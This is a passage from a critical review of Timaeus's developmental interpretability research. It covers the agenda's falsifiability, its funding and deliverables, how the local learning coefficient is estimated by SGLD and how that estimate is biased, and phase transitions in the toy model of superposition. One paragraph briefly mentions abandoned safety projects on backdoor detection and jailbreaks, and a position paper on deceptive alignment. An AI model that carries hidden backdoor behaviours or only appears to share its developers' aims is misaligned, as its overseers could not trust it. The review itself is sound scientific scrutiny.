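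The working hypothesis was a separate claim that enough of a network's structure would form in phase transitions for researchers to organise interpretability around them. The four did not expect all of the structure to form this way, and they did not say how much would be enough.

They listed four ways in which the programme could fail:

- **Too infrequent:** A few large structures, such as induction heads, form in transitions, but almost everything else develops gradually.
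- **Too frequent:** Transitions happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no effective way to pick out the important ones.
- **Too large:** Many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to reinterpret the whole of it each time.
- **Too isolated:** Important structures form in transitions, but nobody can combine them into an account of the finished network.

They had some evidence against transitions being too large. For example, earlier experiments had shown that networks can perform very well even when trained only within a very small subspace of their parameters.

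The list is the closest the agenda comes to specifying results that would refute it, but it includes no thresholds. It also concerns the working hypothesis more than the conjecture. If only induction heads and a few other structures formed suddenly, each in a genuine phase transition, the conjecture would be true but the programme would be of little use. If most structure formed in sudden events unrelated to the posterior, researchers could organise their work around those events without singular learning theory.

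The four also claimed in the agenda that researchers had already verified "by hand" how SGD and the posterior are related in the toy model of superposition, a very small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had used to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. But they described this work as preliminary, and the first task in their plan was to complete the analysis of the model. Anything already found in the toy model cannot count as a prediction the agenda made in advance. The same goes for induction heads, which were already known, although how the LLC would behave while they formed was still an open question.

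### The six-month plan and its funding

The first phase of the plan was to last six months and consist of "sanity checks". The same team raised $144,650 for it on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, under the title *Scoping Developmental Interpretability*. The team wrote more confidently in the proposal than in the agenda, saying they had reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process". They planned to look for signs that transitions were present or absent in a variety of models, and expected to gather enough evidence in six months "to confirm" that the programme was viable. They did not say what result would lead them to conclude that it wasn't.

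Most of the deliverables were analyses, which researchers could complete whatever they found. Timaeus described the results in *Timaeus's First Four Months* in February 2024, and Hoogland reported to the donors on each deliverable.

| Task in the 2023 plan | State in early 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the analysis of the toy model of superposition | Chen and colleagues had published it in 2023 | |
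| Analyse the formation of induction heads in a similar way | Hoogland and colleagues had published it in 2024 | |
| Detect transitions in varied models, "from vision to code" | Results for deep linear networks and small transformers, but none for vision models | Transformers that sort lists added by early 2025 |
| Classify the weights at each transition into state and control variables | Not done, but planned for "the next few months" | Same wording in the final report to donors; no mention in Timaeus's review of 2024 |
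| Work out what the network computes at each transition and compare this with its final structure | Partly done | Further work on how individual attention heads develop |

The division into state and control variables comes from the mathematics of sudden change, where small changes in the control variables can make the state variables jump. The division would have shown which weights drive a transition and which respond to it. Neither Timaeus's February 2024 report nor its review of 2024 mentions a result for the singular fluctuation, one of the agenda's two proposed detectors.

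Hoogland called the project "a major success" and told the donors that the theory's main predictions had been validated in several settings, but his summary did not list them. In its February 2024 report, Timaeus wrote that changes in the LLC "predict" phase transitions in toy models, deep linear networks and transformers with up to 3 million parameters. Timaeus seems to have meant that the LLC changes when a transition occurs, since the report also describes the LLC as detecting transitions.

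### From phase transitions to developmental stages

Timaeus also revised its terminology in February 2024. Its researchers had found transitions in small transformers that were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast measured in SGD steps, so they began to call them "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology.

The change made the claim harder to refute. In July 2023 the four researchers had argued that phase transitions would be easy to find because measurable quantities change so sharply at them. Their conjecture was also about events that other people had already noticed and named. A developmental stage can be slow, can have little visible effect on the loss, and may become visible only when researchers plot the LLC. A slow change would have been hard to reconcile with the original claim, but it is consistent with the new version. In Lakatos's terms,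 researchers adjusted the protective belt after seeing a result. The adjustment would still be progressive if it led to unexpected findings, and Timaeus claimed that it had, since looking for changes in geometry had revealed "hidden" transitions that nobody knew about.

The working hypothesis became weaker at the same time. In 2023 the hypothesis was that enough structure forms in phase transitions to make them "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". In February 2024 Timaeus expected that enough important structure forms in discrete stages to make developmental interpretability "a viable perspective". There was still no threshold for "enough", and researchers would now also have to decide which structures are important.

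In a second funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* (mid-2024), Timaeus stated that larger models do not go through the same "sharp" transitions as smaller ones, but that "the same theory applies" to their stages. It gave the example of stages in which the loss hardly changes while the LLC falls substantially. Only the lower-order terms in the free energy formula could allow such a fall, and the proposal contains no calculation of them. Commenting on the proposal, Adam Gleave, an informal adviser to Timaeus, praised the team's work but said he would need more evidence than usual to accept the approach. He had seen other elegant approximations to neural networks turn out to explain little.

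In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a November 2024 AXRP interview with Filan, Hoogland described the theory's predictions more carefully. He said that, at least in a Bayesian setting, it makes "pretty concrete predictions" about which changes can occur during development, and that much of the work is finding out how far these predictions carry over to SGD. The 2023 conjecture had asserted that the correspondence holds in most cases, but Hoogland treated its extent as an open question.

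Timaeus listed the theory's basic predictions in *Timaeus in 2024*, published in February 2025, and reported that it had verified them. The predictions are that networks learn in stages, that these stages correspond to specific structures in the training data, and that researchers can find the stages by tracking changes in local geometry.

The first was partly known in 2023, when the agenda cited several papers on sudden or stepwise learning. It also does not follow from the free energy formula alone, which does not specify the number of stages. The second is not in the agenda, which proposed a link between transitions and structures inside the network. The third repeats the agenda's claim about detection. That claim was still unsettled for realistic models in 2023 because it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities in them.

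### Later changes of aim

Timaeus planned some of its later changes from its founding in October 2023, when it expected to broaden its research and create safety evaluations based on an understanding of a model's internal structure. In February 2024 it added two research directions, one on how networks behave on unfamiliar kinds of data and one on which solutions training favours. It also expected to know by the middle of 2024 whether automated discovery of circuits was feasible, and aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year.

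A year later, Timaeus reported that it could estimate the LLC in models with billions of parameters, more than GPT-2 has. It gave no verdict on automated circuit discovery but expected new techniques for it during 2025. Its agenda was now organised around an "S4 correspondence" instead of phase transitions. The correspondence is between four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path of training, and the algorithms in the finished network. Timaeus was also developing susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to small changes in its data and do not require following it through training.

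The mid-2024 proposal asked for $670,000 for four safety projects and raised $80,680. Hoogland closed it in August 2026, explaining that, because of the shortfall and changing priorities, the team had not tried to complete all four. They did not build the planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), although someone else succeeded with a related method. They also dropped a project on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and never published a study of whether the LLC can distinguish memorisation from real ability. The project on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, led to a position paper and further research on how training data shape models. These projects applied the theory, so dropping them is not evidence against the 2023 conjecture.

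By then Timaeus had merged into a larger organisation. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus's researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had founded Sequent, a nonprofit, to pursue a range of neglected approaches to the safety of superintelligent AI. Sequent, since renamed Resolution, plans to use theory to decide which directions of automated research are promising.

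## Does the measured number match the quantity in the theory?

Researchers estimate the LLC of a trained network by sampling nearby parameters and recording how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues devised the standard procedure, and Hoogland and colleagues used it in their study of transformers.

### From the definition to an estimate

Suppose one could draw parameters near a minimum w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w)). The number β is called the inverse temperature, and a higher β concentrates the samples at lower losses. If the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that the amount of parameter space with an extra loss of about t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβt) gives an average extra loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average by nβ recovers λ. For L = w², the average extra loss is 1/(2nβ), which gives 1/2. For L = w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ), which gives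 1/4. The estimator is therefore

λ̂(w*) = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe proved in 2013 that, at this temperature, the average of n·Lₙ(w) matches the leading terms of the free energy. They draw the samples by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w = w*.
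2. Pick a random batch of examples and compute its loss and gradient at w.
3. Change w by (η/2)·[−nβ·(gradient) + γ·(w* − w)], where η is the step size. The second term pulls w back towards w*.
4. Add random Gaussian noise of variance η to every parameter.
5. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early samples, average the remaining batch losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The noise keeps w from settling at the bottom of the valley, and the pull keeps it from drifting into a different one. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method is practical for large networks.

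With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. For a network with an LLC of 1,000, the loss would then rise by only 0.014 on average, and an error of 0.001 in that average would change the LLC estimate by 72.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues found that accuracy depends most on the step size, η. If η is too small, the samples don't spread out fully in the time available and the estimate is too low. If η is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the calculation fail. Larger networks need smaller steps, and therefore more of them. In their tests, η fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks with about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with 100 million, while the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000.

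To choose the step size η without knowing the right answer, they calculate what share of steps an older sampler would accept, and aim for 90–95%. That sampler rejects steps with large numerical errors, so a lower rate means the step size should be reduced, although their written instructions say to increase it, apparently by mistake. They also plot the loss during sampling and keep only the part after it has levelled off, which in most of their experiments was the last 10%. If the loss is still drifting upward at the end, even slowly, the estimate can be seriously low.

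The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled towards w*. If the pull is weak, the sampler may find a region with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative, but if it is strong, the samples reflect the pull more than the shape of the loss. For difficult cases Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, but they used 100 for a small language model and a handwritten-digit classifier.

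In theory, n determines β, but in practice the choice of β varies too. For the language model, β was set to 1/log 100. Each training batch contained 100 sequences, whereas the whole training run used about 5 million.

### Tests on deep linear networks

The best test is to compare estimates with exact values. This is possible for deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by several matrices in turn. One matrix could compute the same function, but having several makes the loss landscape degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of such networks at any depth and width. For two 10 × 10 matrices, when the correct output is always zero, the formula gives 37.5, compared with 100 for a regular model with the same 200 parameters.

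Lau and colleagues reported 545 experiments on randomly generated deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Their estimates were close to Aoyagi's values, both at parameters known to be optimal and at parameters found by SGD. Some other runs diverged and produced no estimate.

However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal parameters, and the LLC at the tested point may be higher. An estimate that matched Aoyagi's value exactly could therefore be too low. In the 10 × 10 example, the LLC is 37.5 when both matrices are zero. If the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, the output is still correct, but changing any of the second matrix's 100 entries raises the loss. The loss behaves like a sum of 100 squares, so the LLC is 50. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* acknowledges that the lowest LLC and the LLC at the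 tested point are distinct, and that they are expected, but not established, to be close.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity. Using results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, they generated optimal parameters whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were "special", the most degenerate in their network, and others were "generic", which are usually less degenerate. They tested special parameters in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, but generic ones only in networks of up to about 10,000, because calculating their exact LLC becomes too slow in larger networks.

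The comparison covered five samplers, including plain SGLD and two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD. Every sampler had a step size at which its average error on special parameters was about zero. But plain SGLD diverged in a significant fraction of runs at the step sizes where it was accurate on average. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less.

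Failures are also easier to notice with RMSPropSGLD than with AdamSGLD. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude, whereas AdamSGLD's get worse gradually, with no obvious warning.

The errors also depended on how degenerate the parameters were. In the small networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic parameters but consistently low ones at special parameters. The adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at generic parameters, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Both patterns exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate parameters. If they also occur in transformers, a change in the LLC during training could look larger than it is.

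In the comparison between special and generic parameters, each sampler's step size was chosen for its accuracy against the known answers. Nobody can do that for a transformer, so these results show how well the samplers can perform when tuned this way, not how well they perform in ordinary use.

### Why success on these networks may not carry over

No theorem explains why the samplers work even for deep linear networks. Standard proofs that Langevin sampling converges rely on the gradient growing at most linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is greater than 1.

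Gradient steps can diverge on the loss w⁴. Its gradient is 4w³, so a gradient step of size s takes w to w·(1 − 4sw²). If w² is greater than 1/(2s), the step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by a larger factor. In practice, most runs stay close enough to w* to avoid this. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe explaining why local sampling works as an open theoretical problem.

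They also point out that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. In these networks, the LLC is always half the local codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of optimal parameters nearby. In other models it can be lower. For L = w⁴, the codimension is 1, but the LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2 because the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic near the minimum. The benchmark therefore includes points where sets of optimal parameters cross, but no minima of this kind. Such minima were one of the main reasons for preferring the LLC to a count of flat directions.

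Exact values are unavailable for the networks people most want to study, including transformers and image classifiers such as ResNet18, but researchers can still check whether estimates for them are consistent. For a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. This shows that small batches introduced little error, but both samplers could share some other error.

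Another test rescaled the weights of two adjacent ReLU layers without changing the network's function. The estimate stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude of scaling, as the theory requires. But the step size for each layer had to be adjusted by hand, using the chosen scaling factor. Without that adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps.

### What exact mathematics covers

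Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks and of some networks with one hidden layer, including some with ReLU units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds for a broader class of networks with one hidden layer (the title also counts the input and output layers). The activation function must be analytic, which excludes ReLU but includes swish, a smooth function of similar shape. The network must also be able to reproduce the true distribution exactly.

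Kurumadani interprets the bound on λ as a shopping problem. For example, suppose a network has one input, three swish units and one output, and the correct output is always zero. At the point where all six weights are zero, the shopper has a budget of 3, the number of weights going into the hidden units, and wants up to 3 items, the number of weights coming out. The prices are the powers of x in the Taylor series of swish (1, 2, 4 and so on), with one item at each price. A budget of 3 buys the items priced 1 and 2. Since 2λ is at most the number of items bought, λ is at most 1, whereas a regular model with six parameters would have λ = 3.

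With a single input, the rule matches earlier exact results. With two or more inputs, the bound is higher than the true coefficient in some cases with linear activation. An upper bound can reveal that an estimate is too high but not that it is too low, and estimates are expected to be too low when the sampler has not run long enough. These results cover only networks with one hidden layer, so they can't be used to check the LLC of a transformer.

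### Measuring before training has finished

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss. Developmental interpretability needs LLC estimates throughout training, when the parameters are usually not at a minimum. The estimator still returns a number at those points, but the number doesn't have the meaning that the theory gives the LLC.

Suppose that the current parameters have a loss higher by δ than a nearby minimum, and that the sampler finds this minimum and explores around it. The average loss is then λ/(nβ) above the minimum, but the calculation subtracts the higher loss at the starting point. The estimate is therefore

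λ̂ ≈ λ − nβδ.

With nβ = 72,400, a δ of 0.001 lowers the estimate by about 72, which can make it negative. If δ shrinks as training proceeds, the estimated LLC rises even if the LLC of the nearby minimum stays the same. A stronger pull or a shorter run can keep the sampler from descending, but the sampler then explores less of the surrounding valley. It helps to check whether the loss falls below its starting value during sampling, which would indicate that the starting point was not a minimum.

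One reply is to study the sampled neighbourhood itself. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) associates a "local Bayesian model" with each point on the training path, which is the posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on that point. Averages over this distribution are well defined whether or not the point is a minimum. But away from a minimum, the volume law no longer guarantees that multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives the coefficient in the free energy formula.

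### Finite tolerances and the strength of the pull

Even at an exact minimum, the estimator never reaches the limit ε → 0 in which the theory defines λ. Its samples have an extra loss of around λ/(nβ), so it measures how volume changes at about that tolerance. The pull towards w* adds a further distortion. For a single direction with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the LLC is 1/2 for every positive h. The estimator, with perfect sampling, gives

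λ̂ = ½·nβh/(nβh + γ).

The next table shows the result for a million examples.

| Curvature h | True LLC | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.439 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.034 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.004 |

Directions with weak curvature add little to the estimate, and γ determines how weak the curvature must be for this to happen. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. If training increased the curvature in many weakly curved directions, the estimate would rise while the LLC stayed constant.

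Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ. They have not proved this or found the exact conditions. A proof would apply to large n, so it would not remove the distortion in the table.

A finite tolerance can also make one kind of minimum look like another. The loss 0.001·w² + w⁴ has an LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. With a million examples and no term pulling samples toward the minimum, the estimator would give about 0.29, close to the 1/4 for w⁴ alone, because most samples lie where the quartic term matters more.

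The estimate may still be useful, because real data sets are finite and the shape of the loss at a finite tolerance may be more relevant to training than its shape in the limit. In 2023, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari proposed a related measure, the "learning capacity", which Lau and colleagues describe as a version of the learning coefficient for finite n. But anyone who takes this view should compare measurements with predictions for the same tolerance, not with the limiting formula.

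### The loss of a language model

The theory assumes that the loss is minus the log likelihood of independent examples. For a language model, the natural independent example is a whole stretch of text, whose log likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to successive tokens. Hoogland and colleagues instead average over token positions, as is usual in training, which divides the loss for a text of 1,024 tokens by 1,023.

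Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the theoretical LLC, but it changes the estimator. Dividing the loss by 1,023 while keeping n and β fixed affects sampling in the same way as dividing β by 1,023, so the samples spread much further. Treating each token, rather than each text, as an example would partly compensate, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, so it is unclear which n to use in β = 1/log n.

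### Are comparisons more reliable than single values?

Lau and colleagues compare ResNet18 networks that differ in one respect, such as the learning rate, and don't treat the individual values as calibrated. They use the same sampling settings for every network in a comparison. They chose these settings in a calibration run before each set of comparisons, which limits their freedom to adjust them until the results look right. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, but report that these were rare and did not change the curves.

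The benchmark gives some support for relying on comparisons between LLC estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated how often two estimates were in the same order as the true LLCs. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. They also began to order networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

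But these comparisons were between networks of very different sizes. In the class with about 10 million parameters, for example, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000 and depths from 2 to 20 layers, so many of the true LLCs must have been far apart. Ordering two checkpoints of one network can be much harder. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the estimated LLC rose by 26.4 in one stage of training and fell by only 1.57 in another. Correctly ordering very different networks is weak evidence that the estimates can be trusted for a change as small as 1.57.

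Using the same sampler settings throughout training removes an error from the comparison only if the error is the same at each point. The remaining drop in loss, the weakly curved directions and the sampler's response to degeneracy can all change during training, so the error may change too. A rise or fall in the estimated LLC is more convincing if it appears at several values of γ, β and the step size, and if repeated sampling runs agree. Large changes that pass these checks are better evidence than any single LLC value.

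The estimated LLC also depends on the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training. RMSPropSGLD produced consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of error. This is a reason to repeat earlier measurements made with plain SGLD, though it does not show that they were wrong.

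### Evidence from outside the original group

Both main validation studies are by researchers involved in the programme. Kurumadani, at the University of Osaka, notes that many studies rely on estimated coefficients and that exact values would help validate those estimates, but provides bounds rather than a new test of the sampler.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues include researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but Hitchcock also co-wrote the benchmark. They used local sampling to study a transformer that had learned to generate grids of occupied and empty sites, with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. Their measurements suggested that the path rule would be easier to learn from grids with a lower density of occupied sites. When they retrained the model on more of these grids, it learned the rule faster. This test is useful because it compares the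 measurements with the results of new training runs, but it tests susceptibilities, not the numerical accuracy of the LLC.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of interpretability, lists developmental interpretability among six research orientations and includes the LLC in an appendix on mathematical foundations. It also cites recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Inclusion in a survey indicates that the method is known beyond its original group, but it is not a replication. To replicate an LLC curve, another team would need to choose its own sampler and settings and find the same rises and falls in the same network.

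## Did the toy model of superposition bear the theory out?

Researchers can only estimate the LLC for most networks, but Chen and colleagues calculated it exactly for several solutions in the toy model of superposition. In their October 2023 paper, they used the free energy formula to predict when the posterior would move from one solution to another, then sampled the posterior to check. They also trained the same network by SGD, so the paper allows a direct comparison between Bayesian learning and SGD.

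### Why the solutions are polygons

The toy model is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it. In the main version, the input is six numbers, called features, which the network compresses to two. Each example has only one nonzero feature, picked at random and given a random value μ between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. The model therefore has 18 parameters. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the features and averaged over examples.

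Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. If feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ), where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the dot product of the two arrows. The correct value is μ when j = i and zero otherwise. Arrows at right angles have a dot product of zero, and arrows further apart have a negative dot product, which the ReLU turns into zero. So two features don't interfere if their arrows are at least 90° apart and their biases aren't positive.

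At most four arrows fit in the plane this way. A square of arrows of length 1, with zero biases, reproduces four features perfectly and ignores the other two. An ignored feature adds 1/3 (the average of μ²) to the loss whenever it occurs. One of the two ignored features occurs in two examples out of six, so the square's loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

Five evenly spaced arrows are only 72° apart, so neighbours interfere. The best pentagon has longer arrows, of length 1.17, and biases of −0.28. When one feature has the value μ, the output for each neighbouring feature is ReLU(0.42μ − 0.28), which is zero unless μ is above about two-thirds. The network therefore reproduces five features with small errors instead of four with none, and its loss falls to 0.069. A hexagon stores all six with larger errors but an even lower loss. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, compares the problem to placing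 electric charges on a sphere to minimise their energy, where some solutions are also regular arrangements.

### The catalogue of solutions

Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss and catalogued 18 families of critical points, where the gradient is zero. All are variants of the square, pentagon and hexagon. In some of the squares, for example, a large negative bias keeps one or more of the four outputs at zero. Chen and colleagues do not claim the catalogue is complete.

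Polygons can also differ in their biases for the features they leave out. If such a bias is negative, the network always outputs zero for that feature, but if it is exactly 1/12, the network gives the same small guess every time, which lowers the loss by about 0.007. A superscript plus marks this guess, so 5⁺ is a pentagon with such a guess for the sixth feature.

For the pentagon, the 5⁺ and the hexagon, the loss is quadratic in every non-flat direction, so the LLC is half the number of those directions. The only way to change a hexagon without changing its loss is to rotate all its arrows together, so it has 17 non-flat directions and an LLC of 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and the sixth bias can also vary within limits, so it has 14 non-flat directions and an LLC of 7. In a 5⁺, the sixth arrow must be zero and its bias 1/12, so the LLC is again 8.5.

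| Solution | Loss | LLC | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺ | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The theory is harder to apply to the squares, because the theorem behind the free energy formula assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, and at a square it is not. Neighbouring arrows of a square are exactly perpendicular, which puts the ReLU at its kink. Chen and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the squares by sampling.

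### The move from pentagon to hexagon

Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055, raises the LLC by 1.5 and raises the constant by 2.75. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75.

At n = 601 both sides are about 12.35, so the posterior should move from pentagons to hexagons at about 601 examples.

To test this, Chen and colleagues generated ten data sets at each of several sizes and drew 3,000 samples from the posterior for each set. They classified every sample by counting its polygon's corners and its positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, many samples lay far from any known critical point, and Chen and colleagues caution against reading much into those results.

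They ran the same comparison with fewer features. With four features, the square has zero loss and should lead at every n, and it did. With five, the pentagon should replace the square as n grows, and the 4⁺ should never lead even though its loss is lower than the plain square's. Both expectations held. The sample size at which the pentagon takes over is a weaker test, because they list four possible LLCs for the square, from 4 to 5.5. Depending on which is right, the formula puts the transition between about 190 and 380 examples.

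The calculated transition at 600 examples agrees with the observed one only when the constant is included. Without it, the calculation gives about 445, well below the observed range. Chen and colleagues took the constant from the prior they sampled with, so they had no number to adjust. But the prior supplies only part of the constant, and they left out the rest. Each extra unit in the constant moves the transition by about 55 examples, so omitted terms of ordinary size could improve the match or spoil it.

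A factor of one half raises a more serious doubt. In the paper's probability model, the log likelihood is minus half the squared error, but the calculation that puts the transition at 601 examples uses the whole squared error. Halving the loss difference moves the calculated transition to about 1,300 examples. If the sampler used the whole squared error, prediction and observation agree. If it used half, as the written description implies, the formula was wrong by a factor of two. The observed crossing suggests that the sampler used the whole squared error, but that inference assumes the theory is correct, so the resulting agreement can't count as evidence for the theory. Chen and colleagues released their code, which should show which version they used.

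### What happened under SGD

In their first training runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples and started from a square with a little noise added. They chose this start so that the network would pass through high-loss solutions, where transitions are easier to see. About a quarter of 30 runs had a transition, in which the loss stayed level near one catalogued solution and then dropped to the level of another. They then started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, and the plateaus in these runs also matched the catalogue.

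Chen and colleagues list eight kinds of transition. Six are between variants of the square, one is from the 4⁺ to the pentagon, and one is from the pentagon to the 5⁺. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, but they report that the solutions were still in the right order.

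Some plateaus may also lie at saddles, which are critical points where the loss decreases in some directions. The LLC is not defined at these points. In a discussion of deep linear networks, Levine points out that the volume of parameters that fit almost as well does not shrink to zero at a saddle, so there is no exponent to measure.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that transitions in SGD training have "Bayesian antecedents", meaning that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior weight of the second overtakes that of the first at some sample size n. The hypothesis does not claim the converse, so the posterior may make transitions that SGD never makes, for instance because a high barrier separates the two solutions.

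SGD transitions lower the loss, so the main thing to check is whether the LLC rises. In an online reply to a sceptic, Murfet argued that for large enough n, an LLC that fails to rise is the only real obstacle to a Bayesian counterpart, and that researchers could check this by estimating the LLC in networks too complicated for proofs. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues also compared the full free energies, including the constants. They found evidence of a counterpart for six of the eight kinds of transition. They could not tell for the other two, because the critical size was so small and so sensitive to the estimates.

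The next table compares four moves. The first two critical sizes come from the paper, and the other two follow from the same formula with the paper's values.

| Move | Fall in loss | Rise in LLC | Critical size | Seen in SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺ to pentagon | 0.035 | 2 (estimated) | about 380 | yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.021 | 1.5 | about 601 | no |
| Pentagon to 5⁺ | 0.007 | 1.5 | about 1,600 | yes |
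| 5⁺ to hexagon | 0.014 | 0 | about 200 | no |

The pentagon-to-hexagon transition, the one the sampling confirmed, never appeared in an SGD run. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen too rarely per step to be noticed. With their training sets of 1,000 examples, the posterior consists mostly of hexagons, yet none of the listed SGD transitions ends in one, so a forecast of where these runs would finish based on the posterior would have been wrong.

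The pentagon-to-5⁺ move is the only SGD transition for which both LLCs are known exactly. It has a Bayesian counterpart, but nobody would notice it in the posterior, because by the time the 5⁺ overtakes the pentagon, at about 1,600 examples, the formula gives the hexagon more than 100 million times the weight of either. This still counts as a success under the hypothesis, which requires only that two solutions change places, wherever they rank.

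The last row shows that the hypothesis rules out less once constants are allowed. The LLC is the same for the 5⁺ and the hexagon, so the leading terms exclude a transition between them. Including the constants produces one, because the prior penalizes the hexagon's longer arrows, though at a size where the formula is unreliable. The hypothesis could therefore have accommodated this transition if SGD had made it.

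A stricter test is whether each successive transition lowers the loss by less per unit of LLC than the one before, as the section on the free energy formula explained it should. The loss falls by about 0.018 per unit from the 4⁺ to the pentagon and by about 0.005 from the pentagon to the 5⁺, which fits the prediction. The other sequences also fit, although most of their LLCs are estimates.

### How much of this was predicted?

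By the standard used here, the sampled move from pentagons to hexagons is a derived prediction. It is a good one because it specifies both solutions and a critical size, and the sampling could have shown a different order or no transition. But the calculation and the test appeared together. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* had already reported preliminary work on this model in July 2023, so some of the results predate the agenda, though the public record does not show which.

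In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had already described the polygons and the sudden drops in the loss, so explaining them is accommodation. The October 2023 paper added the exact loss, the catalogue, the coefficients, the critical size and the sampling experiment. The rise of the estimated LLC during SGD training is at best a derived prediction, because the agenda had not specified whether the LLC should rise or fall.

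Chen and colleagues proposed the antecedent hypothesis in the same paper as the runs that support it, so those runs do not count as a test of an advance prediction. But for networks studied later, the hypothesis is a prediction made in advance, and it is easier to test than the 2023 conjecture. If the constants are small, the LLC should rise whenever a transition lowers the loss.

Success in this model is weak evidence about large networks. The test required a list of the important regions of parameter space and a reliable way to sample the posterior, and neither exists for a language model. Sampling became unreliable even with 18 parameters. At 4,000 examples, most chains stayed near the solution where they started, so the share of hexagons depended mainly on the starting points. The inputs are also artificial, with one active feature at a time, and the solutions are unusually distinct.

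The result still matters because no one could tell from the mathematics alone whether the free energy formula would work at a few hundred examples. If the doubt about the factor of one half resolves in the paper's favour, the formula was accurate there to within about 100 examples. A clear failure would have been hard to blame on poor LLC estimates, because the two coefficients used are exact.

### Later tests

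The closest thing to a new test on the same model is Anish Lakkapragada's experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. By analogy with the speed of chemical reactions, he hypothesized that the time between transitions depends exponentially on the change in free energy, and he trained 60 toy models to test this. The fitted line sloped the opposite way from his hypothesis. The slope reversed when he detected the transitions by a cruder method, without smoothing the loss curve, and he called the experiment inconclusive. Either outcome would have been little evidence for or against the free energy formula, because the formula doesn't predict how long SGD takes. Even in chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and he did not measure the barriers in his models.

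*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also studies phase transitions in the toy model, but these occur between fully trained networks with different settings, rather than during a single network's training or as the posterior is given more data. The paper therefore does not test the antecedent hypothesis.

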